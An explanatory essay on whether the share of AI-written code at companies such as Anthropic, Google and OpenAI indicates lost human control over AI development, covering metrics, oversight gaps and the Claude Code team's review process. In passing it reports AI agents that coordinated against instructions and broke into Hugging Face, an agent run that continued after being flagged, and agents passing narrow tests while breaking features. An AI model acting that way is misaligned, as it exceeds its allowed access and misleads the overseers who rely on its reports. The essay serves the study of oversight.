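# Does the share of AI-written code measure loss of human control over AI development?

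## What authorship and control mean, and why people connect them

Companies that develop AI now use their own AI systems to write much of the software used to build the next ones, including the programs that prepare training data, run experiments, and train and test new models. Some publish an *authorship share*, the fraction of their code that they attribute to AI. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a figure above 80%. Many people read such figures as a sign that humans are losing control over how AI is made.

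The worry predates the figures on AI-written code. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" (Toner, Beers and colleagues, *When AI Builds AI*, 2026). Researchers now use the term *recursive self-improvement* for a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, and each generation speeds up the development of the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, and that workforce produces still better systems. Scarce computing power, long training runs and tasks that are hard to automate could all slow the loop down.

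Writing code is the part of this loop that companies have most visibly handed over to AI, so a rising share of AI-written code looks like a step toward handing over the whole loop. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's 80% figure alongside the company's warning that AI may soon improve itself "without meaningful human involvement". But Scribner points out in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) that crossing the threshold of self-improvement is not dangerous by itself. The feared scenario also requires a lack of human control and AI agents that go rogue. Whether the share of AI-written code indicates a lack of control depends on what the share counts and what control means.

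### How code reaches production

Software teams rarely edit a running product directly. A developer, human or AI, works on a branch, a separate version of the code, and saves the work as commits, which are bundles of changes labeled with an author's name and a short message. When the work is ready, the developer opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add the changes to the shared codebase. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, describes what usually follows in its help page *About pull requests*. Automated checks run, including tests and security scans. Reviewers read and comment on the changed lines, and the developer makes corrections. Once the change passes the required reviews and checks, someone merges it. Merged code then goes to production, meaning the live systems that customers use or, in an AI company, the systems that train and run models. If a change causes a fault,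 the team can *revert* it with a new commit that undoes the old one.

Each team decides which reviews and checks it requires, and some let a change merge by itself once the tests pass. AI can also take over any step: it can draft a change, review it and approve it. An authorship share covers only the drafting. It is a simple ratio:

*authorship share = units of code attributed to AI ÷ all units of code*

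AI-written code can be counted in lines, commits or pull requests, and the choice of unit can completely change the result. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of AI coding tools and compared their results with an earlier count of pull requests. OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests and 843 commits, while Anthropic's Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. Codex therefore accounted for over 99% of the two tools' combined pull requests but about 0.1% of their combined commits. The two counts cover somewhat different periods, but the difference comes mainly from how the tools work. Codex delivers its work through pull requests that projects "squash" on merging, which combines all the commits into one and removes the agent's name. Claude Code usually commits directly and leaves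 a signature.

AI's share of the code also depends on whether it is measured in commits or lines, because commits vary in size. In a small sample from projects that used the coding agent OpenHands, Khosravani and Mockus found that the agent's commits added a median of 52 lines, against 28 for human commits. If a project had 50 AI commits and 50 human commits of these median sizes, AI would have written 50% of the project by commits and 65% by lines.

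The measured share of AI-written code also depends on how commits are attributed. One study found 28,154 commits when it searched only for Claude Code's own account, about 3% of the total it found when it also searched commit messages. Some of the commits found through their messages were written by a person who then listed the AI as co-author. Anyone measuring the share has to decide whether to count those as AI-written.

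### Oversight and the gap

Control is harder to define. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) starts from *oversight*, which an actor has to the extent that they understand the AI research and development process and exercise informed control over it to get the desired outputs. Both understanding and control are necessary, so a change is not overseen by an engineer who understands it perfectly but can't block it, or by a manager who can block it but approves everything unread.

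The definition of control also depends on whose control is meant. If a company replaces most of its researchers with AI, the few executives who remain may have more control than before, while society as a whole has less oversight.

*Oversight demand* is how much oversight the work needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, including people's expertise, time and monitoring tools. *Oversight achieved* is how much actually happens, which may be less than capacity allows if a company is careless or wants to save money. The *oversight gap* is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

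Oversight can be measured crudely in hours of careful review. Suppose a lab's code needs 100 hours of review a week, and its staff could do 90 but actually do 80. The gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved is then 20 hours. The lab adopts AI tools that triple its output, so its code now needs 300 hours of review. Its engineers no longer write code, which gives them time to do 140 hours of review. Oversight achieved has risen by three-quarters, but the gap has grown to 160 hours. In real labs, nobody can measure the demand for oversight directly, partly because people disagree about how much research speed a given amount of safety is worth. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore look at changes in demand and don't specify its absolute level.

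In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. The bottleneck would weaken human oversight if the company reviewed code less carefully to clear the backlog, but not if unreviewed changes waited their turn.

But the company now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. When staff tried this reviewer on past code, it would have caught, before the code reached production, roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Human engineers had missed those bugs. This is decent evidence that AI can add oversight of ordinary mistakes, but weaker evidence that it can catch deliberate sabotage, because an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code.

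### Four meanings of "loss of control"

People who say that humans are losing control of AI development can mean quite different things.

People who describe a loss of control may mean that humans no longer understand the work. In a remark published by Anthropic, one of its employees described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI has warned of a future in which people are "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand".

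People who speak of losing control may mean that humans no longer make the main choices, such as which research to pursue or whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues judge that companies have delegated these choices to AI least, and that people still set the overall direction and make the most consequential decisions about whether to proceed.

A third meaning is that people can no longer stop the work or undo it. This depends on how quickly they can act as well as on whether they have the authority to. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

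Finally, they may mean that AI systems act against instructions. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Any of these can happen without the others. A perfectly obedient system can produce work that nobody understands, and agents can break rules at a company whose engineers still write most of the code by hand. From here on, *human control over AI development* means the ability of responsible people to understand, direct, stop and reverse the work that produces AI systems. Disobedient agents do not by themselves remove that ability, but they test it, and they can destroy it if nobody notices them in time.

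### From authorship to control

The usual argument is that when AI writes more of the code, people delegate more of the work and so understand it less. This makes them less able to correct it, which reduces their control. Each step in this argument is plausible but can fail.

An engineer can have an AI system write code without handing over the rest of the work, by specifying the change in detail and checking the result line by line. Pistillo and colleagues divide delegation into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it, and the share of AI-written code reflects only the first. They also observe that measures of this kind are already saturated or soon will be. A share of 95% can rise only slightly, even if a company later hands over much more of the reviewing and decision-making.

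People disagree most about the link between delegation and understanding. Researchers who stop working on a codebase may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors in it. But programmers have given up such knowledge before. Few write assembly, the low-level instructions close to what a processor executes. They use higher-level languages and let other programs translate, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that this lets them build more complex software that still does roughly what they intend. Some participants in the workshop behind *When AI Builds AI* saw AI tools as one more step in the history of programming aids. The comparison is limited because a translating program follows fixed rules and rarely makes errors, whereas a coding agent interprets loose instructions and can misread them or cheat. On the other hand, AI agents leave extensive logs, which can make their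 work easier to audit than a person's.

Chan, Winter and colleagues fear that people who take less part in AI research will lose the "opportunities and expertise" to find and fix problems. A team can still revert a faulty change without understanding why it failed, but only if someone notices the fault and reverting can repair the damage. Restoring the old code doesn't, for example, fix a model already trained with the faulty version.

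*Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Kelsey Piper, 2026) makes the strongest form of the argument, that AI companies plan to automate AI development and that this will mean "necessarily less and less human oversight". "Necessarily" goes too far, because researchers could in principle closely oversee what AI contributes, as Toner and colleagues concede. They doubt that this will happen in practice, because AI output is already hard to understand and companies are under pressure to move fast. Anthropic reports that Claude's working sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person. Each remaining human check therefore visibly delays the work, and a company that has automated writing code has a growing reason to automate checking it. Authorship and control may well change together, but that depends on what a company decides to do about review, and the share of AI-written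 code does not show that decision.

### Two imaginary labs

Suppose two labs each merge 1,000 changes a week. At Lab A, AI writes 950 of them, or 95%. An engineer reviews each change and can explain it. The team deploys new code to a few machines first and can revert a bad change within minutes.

At Lab B, AI writes only 300 changes, or 30%. But they include changes to the training objective, the code that determines what behavior a new model is rewarded for, and to the software that monitors the lab's AI agents. These changes merge automatically once the tests pass. A mistake in the training objective can shape the next model, which will then write code of its own, and a mistake in the monitoring software can hide other mistakes. The people at Lab B therefore have less control than those at Lab A where it matters most, even though their lab's share of AI-written changes is less than a third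 of Lab A's.

The share also doesn't track changes in control within each lab. If Lab A's engineers get tired and start approving changes without reading them, control falls but the share stays at 95%. If Lab B hires people to build a new website, their hand-written code pushes the share below 30%, but the training objective is no safer than before. The example shows that the share alone would not distinguish labs like these, though because it is invented, it can't show how common they are.

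### Tests for an indicator

Any proposed measure of control should face the questions on which the authorship share just stumbled:

- Does it move when control falls?
- Does it stay still when control does not fall?
- Can people game it, changing the number while control stays as it was?

Medical researchers would call the first two sensitivity and specificity. The last is the subject of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart set out the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. Its best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

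Some employees have inflated measures of their AI use. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an AI assistant. Employees' query counts clustered at 200, and 31% of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. When the company lowered the target to 100, the number of queries fell by 30%, but repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop, so the number of useful queries hardly changed. Amazon also told its engineers to stop "tokenmaxxing", or running up their AI use to look productive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

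Anthropic says it does not reward staff for lines of code, which removes one motive for padding. A company could still want a high authorship share to impress investors, or a low one if regulators began to treat the number as a warning. It could stop labeling AI commits, which would lower the measured share without changing how anyone works.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect no single metric to capture automation or its effects, and recommend combining several so that each makes up for others' weaknesses. Since the companies hold most of the records, this makes it important to ask a fourth question about every indicator: who outside the companies could check it?

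## The published percentages: what companies count when they say AI writes their code

Published shares of AI-written code range from 29% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what people count. The most disputed figure began as a forecast.

### The 90 percent dispute

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview that he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what an app should do and make the overall design decisions, so under his forecast people would remain in charge of the work.

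Dario Amodei did not make clear whose code his forecast covered. Six months later, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* checked the forecast against the software industry as a whole and concluded that it had not come true. Even large companies that advertised their use of AI had reported that it wrote only 25% to 30% of their code.

Amodei defended a narrower version of the prediction. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff began to restate this as 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported the 90% figure as applying to the whole company.

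The qualification makes a large difference. Suppose a company has ten teams that each merge the same amount of code. If AI writes 90% of the code on three of them and 33% on the other seven, the company's average is 50%.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, replied to Amodei within weeks in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It estimated that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams and roughly 50% across the company. These figures were informed guesses based on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees.

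Redwood also explained how someone at Anthropic could honestly arrive at 90%. A researcher might ask Claude for a short program that plots the results of an experiment, run it once and throw it away. Such scripts never enter the shared codebase, and AI writes nearly all of them. If the count includes every piece of code that was at all useful, the AI share is closer to 90% than to 50%. That total could change a good deal depending on whether a single typed command counts as code. Redwood's own definition covered the kind of code that employees write or might have written, mostly merged code, and excluded code that models produce during training.

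Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the percentage in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, and to state exactly how Anthropic had measured it. Redwood expected AI to reach 90% on a reasonable definition between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the original forecast.

Anthropic's staff continued to give different figures. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, Nolan (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying in January that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic. A company spokesperson told Nolan that the figure was between 70% and 90%.

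### What Anthropic's 80 percent counts

In June 2026 Anthropic published a figure and defined it, mostly in a footnote. It counted the lines of code merged to production in May 2026 and could attribute more than 80% of them to Claude. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code.

The footnote also explains that the company's leaders had been saying "90% or more" because they were including scripts and experimental code. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. For example, if Claude wrote 820 of 1,000 merged lines and 980 of 1,000 lines in throwaway scripts, its share would be 82% of the merged code and 90% of all the code.

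Merged code seems the better basis for questions about control, because it stays in use and other code comes to depend on it. But counting only merged code leaves out throwaway scripts, and a mistake in a script that calculates whether an experiment worked can mislead a research team.

Anthropic calls its figure conservative for two reasons. Its system for attributing code misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it does not attribute to Claude include code that ordinary programs generate automatically, which neither Claude nor a person wrote. In an invented example, Anthropic attributes 82 of 100 merged lines to Claude. Of the other 18, Claude wrote 5 that the system missed, a build tool generated 6, and people wrote 7. Claude then wrote 87 of the 94 lines written by either Claude or people, or 93%. Subtracting Anthropic's figure from 100 therefore gives only an upper limit on the share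 that people wrote.

Amodei's forecast is still hard to score because the result depends on how the code is counted. In May 2026, 14 months after he made the forecast, AI's share of Anthropic's merged code was above 80% by the company's count and could have been above 90% by a slightly different one. Anthropic does not explain how it classifies lines that Claude drafts and an engineer then edits, and that choice could also change the figure.

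### Figures from other companies and from surveys

According to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), Google reported the AI-generated share of its new code as 25% in 2024, 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said engineers had approved the AI-generated code, but the 75% measures only authorship.

People easily confuse AI's share of a company's new code with its share of all the company's code. ITPro, for instance, described Google's earlier 25% figure as a share of the company's internal source code. The two shares can be very different. If a company has 10 million lines written by people and adds 1 million in a year, 75% of them written by AI, then AI has written only about 7% of the total.

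Microsoft's often-repeated 30% does seem to describe the stock of existing code. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code "inside of our repos today", and probably all of it in some projects, was "written by software". "Software" could include programs that are not AI. Nolan reports the remark as AI generating about 30% of the company's code, which sounds like a share of new code.

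OpenAI's 80% is the vaguest of the company figures. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) attributes it to Greg Brockman, speaking at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia. According to the article, he could have meant that AI wrote 80% of the lines committed to OpenAI's codebase, or that AI played some part in 80% of the coding work. An engineer who accepts one suggestion and types the rest would count toward the second figure but barely toward the first. Brockman's comment that "it's hard to know what percent is not" fits the second reading better.

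Brockman may not have been describing OpenAI's codebase. JBizNews' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* quotes him as saying that coding tools went from writing 20% to 80% of "your code" during December 2025. In an earlier podcast, according to The Next Web, he had used the same numbers for the fraction of typical engineering tasks that models could do. Even if a model can do 80% of tasks, a company may have given it fewer. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026) reports that he also addressed control at the Sequoia event, saying that OpenAI still makes a human responsible for all the code it merges.

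The claims of 100% come mostly from individuals. Cherny said in January 2026 that Claude Code had written all his code for more than two months, and that he had submitted 27 pull requests one day and 22 the next. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon also reported 100%. These claims are easier to believe than the company-wide ones, since people know whether they have been typing code. But they describe how enthusiasts work, and Cherny is in charge of Claude Code.

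Surveys rely on people's estimates. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, and 979 of them estimated how much of the code they committed or contributed in 2025 came from AI. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives the average as 42%, counting code that AI "generated or significantly assisted". Everyone in the sample had used AI at work in the past year, so the average leaves out the people most likely to answer zero. Respondents expected the share to be 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027.

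Cross (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* that a 2026 survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming software, put AI's share of new code at 47%. In a survey of 200 American technology managers commissioned by the monitoring company New Relic, two-thirds put AI's share of their organization's weekly code between 51% and 75%, but they counted code that AI had "significantly refactored", meaning restructured, as well as code it had generated. EconoTimes notes that averaging such results would not produce a figure for the industry.

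Researchers outside a company can count public code. A study in the journal *Science*, which Nolan cites, found in January 2026 that AI had written about 29% of American Python functions on GitHub. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives the newest figure, which counts pull requests instead of functions. It reports that agents wrote the first draft of 17% of GitHub's pull requests in March 2026 and of more than 40% in September.

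| Figure | What counts as AI's | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, over 80% (May 2026) | Lines that the company can attribute to Claude | All lines merged to production, including auto-generated ones |
| Anthropic's leaders, 90% or more | Claude's code, including scripts and experiments | All code, merged or not |
| Google, 75% (April 2026) | AI-generated code that engineers approved | New code, in an unstated unit |
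| OpenAI, about 80% (spring 2026) | Lines AI wrote, or work AI took part in | Committed lines, or coding work |
| Boris Cherny, 100% (January 2026) | Code that Claude Code wrote | One engineer's own code over two months |
| Sonar, 42% (for 2025) | Code AI generated or significantly assisted | Respondents' own code, by their estimate |
| JetBrains, 47% (2026) | AI-generated code | Surveyed developers' code |
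| New Relic, mostly 51–75% (2026) | Code AI generated or significantly refactored | An organization's weekly output, by managers' estimate |
| *Science*, about 29% (January 2026) | Functions AI wrote | American Python functions on GitHub |
| GitHub, over 40% (September 2026) | Pull requests that began as an agent's draft | All pull requests on the platform |

### Share against volume

A percentage also hides how much code there is. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer since 2024 makes this easy to see. Call the 2024 amount 1 unit. The lines that Anthropic does not attribute to Claude are then:

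*lines not attributed to Claude = total lines × (1 − Claude's share)*

With 8 units in total and an AI share of at least 80%, people write at most 8 × 0.2, or 1.6 units. In 2024 they wrote nearly all of the 1 unit produced. So engineers could in principle be writing about 60% more code by hand than they did in 2024, even though AI writes four-fifths of the total. If Claude's share were 87.5%, people would write 1 unit, about the same as in 2024. If it were 95%, they would write 0.4 units.

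Engineers at Anthropic have probably not been typing more. Some of the 1.6 units is auto-generated code or code by Claude that the company failed to attribute, and Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing code "rather than typing it themselves". One employee had written no code for about five months. This conclusion comes from what people say about their work and could not be inferred from the share of AI-written code.

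People on GitHub as a whole seem to be starting more work than before, though a reader who saw only the percentages might think they were starting less. Agents opened about 110 million pull requests in September, roughly six times as many as in March, so they opened about 18 million in March. That was 17% of the March total, which means people opened about 90 million. If the agents' share in September was just over 40%, people opened as many as 165 million that month. The number of pull requests opened by people grew as long as the agents' share in September was below 55%.

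Anthropic's essay gives two different baselines for the eightfold figure. In one place it compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, and in another it compares current output with the average for 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer was flat through 2024 and rose during 2025, so the longer period has the higher average. If output in 2025 was twice the earlier level, for example, the five-year average would be 1.2 times that level, and an eightfold increase over the average would be 9.6 times that level. The company may have rounded both results to eight. The calculation above is also only approximate, because it combines a figure for the typical engineer with a share for the whole company.

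Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that eight times the lines "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Other measures give smaller numbers. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated four times as much output as they would have had without AI, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the speed of development at the company in the fall. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR found it was about twice as fast as a year earlier. These figures measure different things from different starting points, but together they suggest that much of the additional code contributes little to progress.

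METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Other researchers therefore can't retrace how METR reached its estimate.

### How much attention each line gets

For control, the growth in volume may matter more than the share. The average attention that a merged line receives is:

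*attention per line = time spent reviewing ÷ lines merged*

This formula does not include Claude's share of the code. Suppose that in 2024 an engineer merged 100 lines a day and a colleague spent an hour reviewing them, or 36 seconds a line. If the engineer now merges 800 lines a day and the colleague still spends an hour, each line gets 4.5 seconds. Review time per line falls to an eighth whether AI wrote 10% of the lines or 90%.

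Reviewing time has probably increased, since engineers who type less have more time to read, but working hours limit how far it can rise. If people spent a quarter of their time reviewing in 2024 and now did nothing else, they would spend four times as long reviewing, and reviewing time per line would still fall by half.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that staff come nowhere near reading everything their agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half the working week to read all their agents' output. Meetings also take up time that could go to reading, and the median employee spends 20% more time in them than a year ago, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in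 *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

Staff have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing. According to a Korean summary of their report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), this work grew from 10% to 22% of the total. Whether it makes up for reading less code depends on what the tools reveal. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about accidents in complex systems, connects the report to an old finding from safety science that automation changes the kind of work people do and does not simply reduce it. Reading code does not train someone to monitor agents on a dashboard.

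Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, took a different approach to the eightfold figure in a post on LessWrong, a discussion site. If every line of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as design, discussion and review, faster coding can raise output only until that other work takes up all of an engineer's time. One reader calculated that if engineers used to spend half their time on things other than coding, even instant coding could at most double their output. Under the same assumption, output could rise eightfold only if the other work originally took no more than an eighth of their time.

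That seems too little for a senior engineer. More likely, the rule no longer holds, and people now do less design, discussion and review per line than they used to. This could be harmless if the additional lines are trivial or if AI does some of that work well. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the modeling assumptions.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare earlier and later adopters of AI coding tools. They found that after firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger fraction of the changes. As a result, part of the gain in coding speed never turned into finished software. Longer reviews with more comments are evidence against falling attention, though they could also mean that the agents' code needed more correction.

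*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers. In it, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organizations had AI agents review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which funded the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if readers believe that human reviewers are overwhelmed. But Chen and Stratton's records also show the bottleneck.

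### Near 100 percent

Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI's share of code can saturate. For example, suppose that people at a company keep writing 1 unit of code while AI's output grows. When the total is 8 units, AI's share is 87.5%. When the total reaches 80 units, the share is 98.75%. The company now has more than ten times as much AI-written code to check, but AI's share has risen by only about 11 points.

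One remedy is to report the ratio of AI lines to other lines. When Google's AI share rose from 25% to 50% to 75%, this ratio tripled each time, from 1:3 to 1:1 to 3:1. At 99% it would be 99:1. Errors in attribution limit this remedy because, near 100%, they are larger than the changes the ratio is meant to show. If a company fails to attribute 3% of its lines, it can't tell a true share of 97% from one of 99%, although the ratios are about 32:1 and 99:1.

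Even a better ratio would not show how much control people hand over to AI. An engineer whose code is already 100% AI-written may begin by describing each function to the AI and reading every line it writes. A few months later, the same engineer may describe only the goal and read a summary. After that, one agent may assign work to others overnight, and the engineer may look at the results in the morning. The engineer gives up more control at each step, but the share stays at 100%.

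By Anthropic's own account, its staff first copied short snippets from a chatbot into their editors, then let agents write whole files, and now hand over hours of work to agents that can delegate to other agents. But Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company estimates Claude leads only 26% of its AI research and development work.

### Lines of unequal importance

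A line of test code counts as much as a line of the training objective. If Claude writes 9,995 lines of tests for a website in the same week that an engineer changes 5 lines of the training objective, AI's share for the week is 99.95%. If the two swap tasks, the share falls to 0.05%, although the company has let AI change what its next model will learn to do.

Small changes regularly have large effects in this kind of software. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The cause was a single obscure debugging flag, a setting that takes up a line at most, so the fault and its repair involved almost no code. Claude found the flag in about two hours, and an engineer would have needed two or three days.

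AI makes unimportant code much quicker to write. Anthropic's staff use Claude for exploratory tools and for cleanup they had put off for years, much of which nobody would otherwise have done. Such work raises the share of code written by AI without taking over work that people were doing. Redwood Research expected this in 2025, and guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. A reader expected at least a fourfold gain, and objected that so small a gain would mean the quality of merged code had collapsed, because engineers are responsible for whatever they submit. But the gain could be small even if quality held up, because some well-written code, such as a program for viewing experiment results, matters little.

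The share is easy to inflate because some lines of code matter more than others. Semafor reports that Meta set a target similar to Google's 75% for mid-2026. A team under pressure to reach such a target could have an AI write thousands of lines of extra tests and still write the difficult parts by hand. A company that wanted a lower number could check in large auto-generated files, which would increase the total number of lines but not the number written by AI.

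### The case for the measure

Despite its criticism, Redwood Research thought AI's share of merged lines was worth tracking because it provides some information about automation and is much easier to measure than the overall speedup from AI. A company that labels its AI-written changes can calculate the share automatically every day, whereas finding out whether engineers understand their code takes up their time.

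The share also helps to show how exposed a company is to errors by AI. If AI-written lines contain faults at a certain rate, then:

*expected faults from AI = fault rate × AI's share × total lines*

If the "low single digits" before Claude Code means 3%, Claude's output per engineer at Anthropic has grown more than 200-fold, from about 0.03 units to at least 6.4. At a constant fault rate, faults in Claude's code would have grown in the same proportion. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that engineers at the company delete and revert agent-written code at the same rate as human-written code, so the exposure per line may be no worse than before. But at an equal rate, eight times as much code still means eight times as many reverts, and people only revert the faults they notice.

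Exposure also matters for a reason that a fault rate doesn't capture. Different engineers make different mistakes, but if one model writes most of a company's code, a weakness in that model can appear throughout the code, and a model that someone had tampered with would have access to nearly everything. A high share of AI-written code shows that a company has this concentration of risk, whatever its reviewers do about it.

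A very low share is more informative than a high one. If AI writes 2% of a company's merged lines, reviewers can't be overwhelmed by AI-written code, and engineers are not losing their skills from lack of practice. Anthropic was roughly in that position until early 2025. The low share could have reassured anyone worried at the time that its staff no longer understood the codebase because Claude had written it, but only up to a point, since 2% of a large codebase is easily enough to contain the whole training objective.

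Anthropic's share of AI-written code rose from low single digits to over 80% in about 15 months. That speed makes it harder to assume that other tasks, including review, will pass to AI slowly enough for companies to work out new safeguards.

Outsiders can't yet check any of the company figures. The Next Web cites Han-Chung Lee, a machine learning engineer, who argues that companies tend to produce internal AI statistics to meet adoption targets and that nobody can independently audit them. The studies of GitHub avoid this problem, but they cover only public code, and the code that trains frontier models is private. AI companies could make their figures more useful by publishing separate shares for the training code, the software that monitors agents, and everything else. An assessor with access to the codebase could then recompute those shares from the commit history, if the commits were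 labeled correctly.

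## How the Claude Code team reviews code that Claude writes

Claude writes about 90% of the code in Claude Code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, explains how the team decides which of that code a person has to look at.

The team changed its review process because of the volume of code. Changes landing per day in Anthropic's monorepo, a single large repository that many teams share, rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At five minutes per change, reading September's volume would take 2,500 hours a day, the full-time work of more than 300 people. Claude Code has a separate repository, but Wang and colleagues report a lot of pressure there too and say they "did move most of the reading to machines".

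### The life of a change

A change to Claude Code starts on an engineer's laptop or with a request to Claude in the chat program Slack. Willison (2026) reports in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that Claude's Slack integration lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests.

Claude has to produce evidence that a change works before anyone opens a pull request. The team gives it something to run or compare against, such as tests, a build or a screenshot of the intended design, and asks to see the output. A second agent then reads the changed lines without seeing the conversation that produced them. Osmani (2026) says in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that an engineer with such evidence can run dozens or hundreds of Claudes at a time, instead of the one or two they could run if they had to check everything themselves. Above all,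 Osmani recommends end-to-end tests, which use the software as a customer would, because an agent can pass narrower tests and still break the feature.

Once the pull request is open, automated tests run on several platforms, and a failure blocks the merge. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each suspected bug, and only bugs that pass the vote appear on the pull request, ranked by severity. Claude does a separate security review, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

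凤凰网's *Claude能自己批代码了！8个月前还说那是人的事* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a bug that Anthropic used to demonstrate the reviewer. A developer had written code that waits before contacting a busy server again. The code treated the server's "retry after" message as a number of seconds, but the message can also contain a date. Given a date, the code would wait zero seconds and flood the server with requests. The reviewer checked related files to confirm that this could happen before it reported the bug.

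A classifier model then rates the risk of each change and decides whether it needs approval from no one, one person or two. According to 凤凰网, documentation and features that are not yet open to users count as low risk and need no approval. A small set of the most dangerous changes needs approval from two people. Changes to billing, login checks and automated tests always need approval from at least one. The software developer paddo (2026) notes in the blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude* that an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

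O'Reilly reports that for most pull requests, the human who approves the change skims it for design mistakes and obvious problems and assumes that the code works.

After approval, the tests run again on the latest version of the codebase. New features go first to Anthropic's employees, behind a switch that can quickly turn them off, and then gradually to customers. The author and an engineer on call watch for trouble and can revert the change.

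The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, "who can be the author", without an increase in reverts or incidents. It tracks the number of human approvals and human comments per pull request, and how long each change waits for a person. These figures measure human control much more closely than the share of AI-written code does. But the team wants to lower them, so it would count a fall in human review as a success as long as reverts and incidents did not rise.

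### Fifty rounds overnight

The process has failed in ways that the share of AI-written code would not show. One night, a Claude agent writing code and another reviewing it passed one pull request back and forth more than 50 times before its author stopped them. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

More review does not always help, because each correction is new code that may contain new bugs. In a pull request about refunds, paddo saw every round of review turn up more bugs, some of which may have come from the previous round's corrections. A reviewer can also keep finding faults that were there before the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the team's AI reviewers spent most of its effort on existing code.

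The author's ability to stop the agents mattered more for control than who had written the code. The cap of three rounds protects the team even better because it works when everyone is asleep.

### More changes, a smaller share reverted

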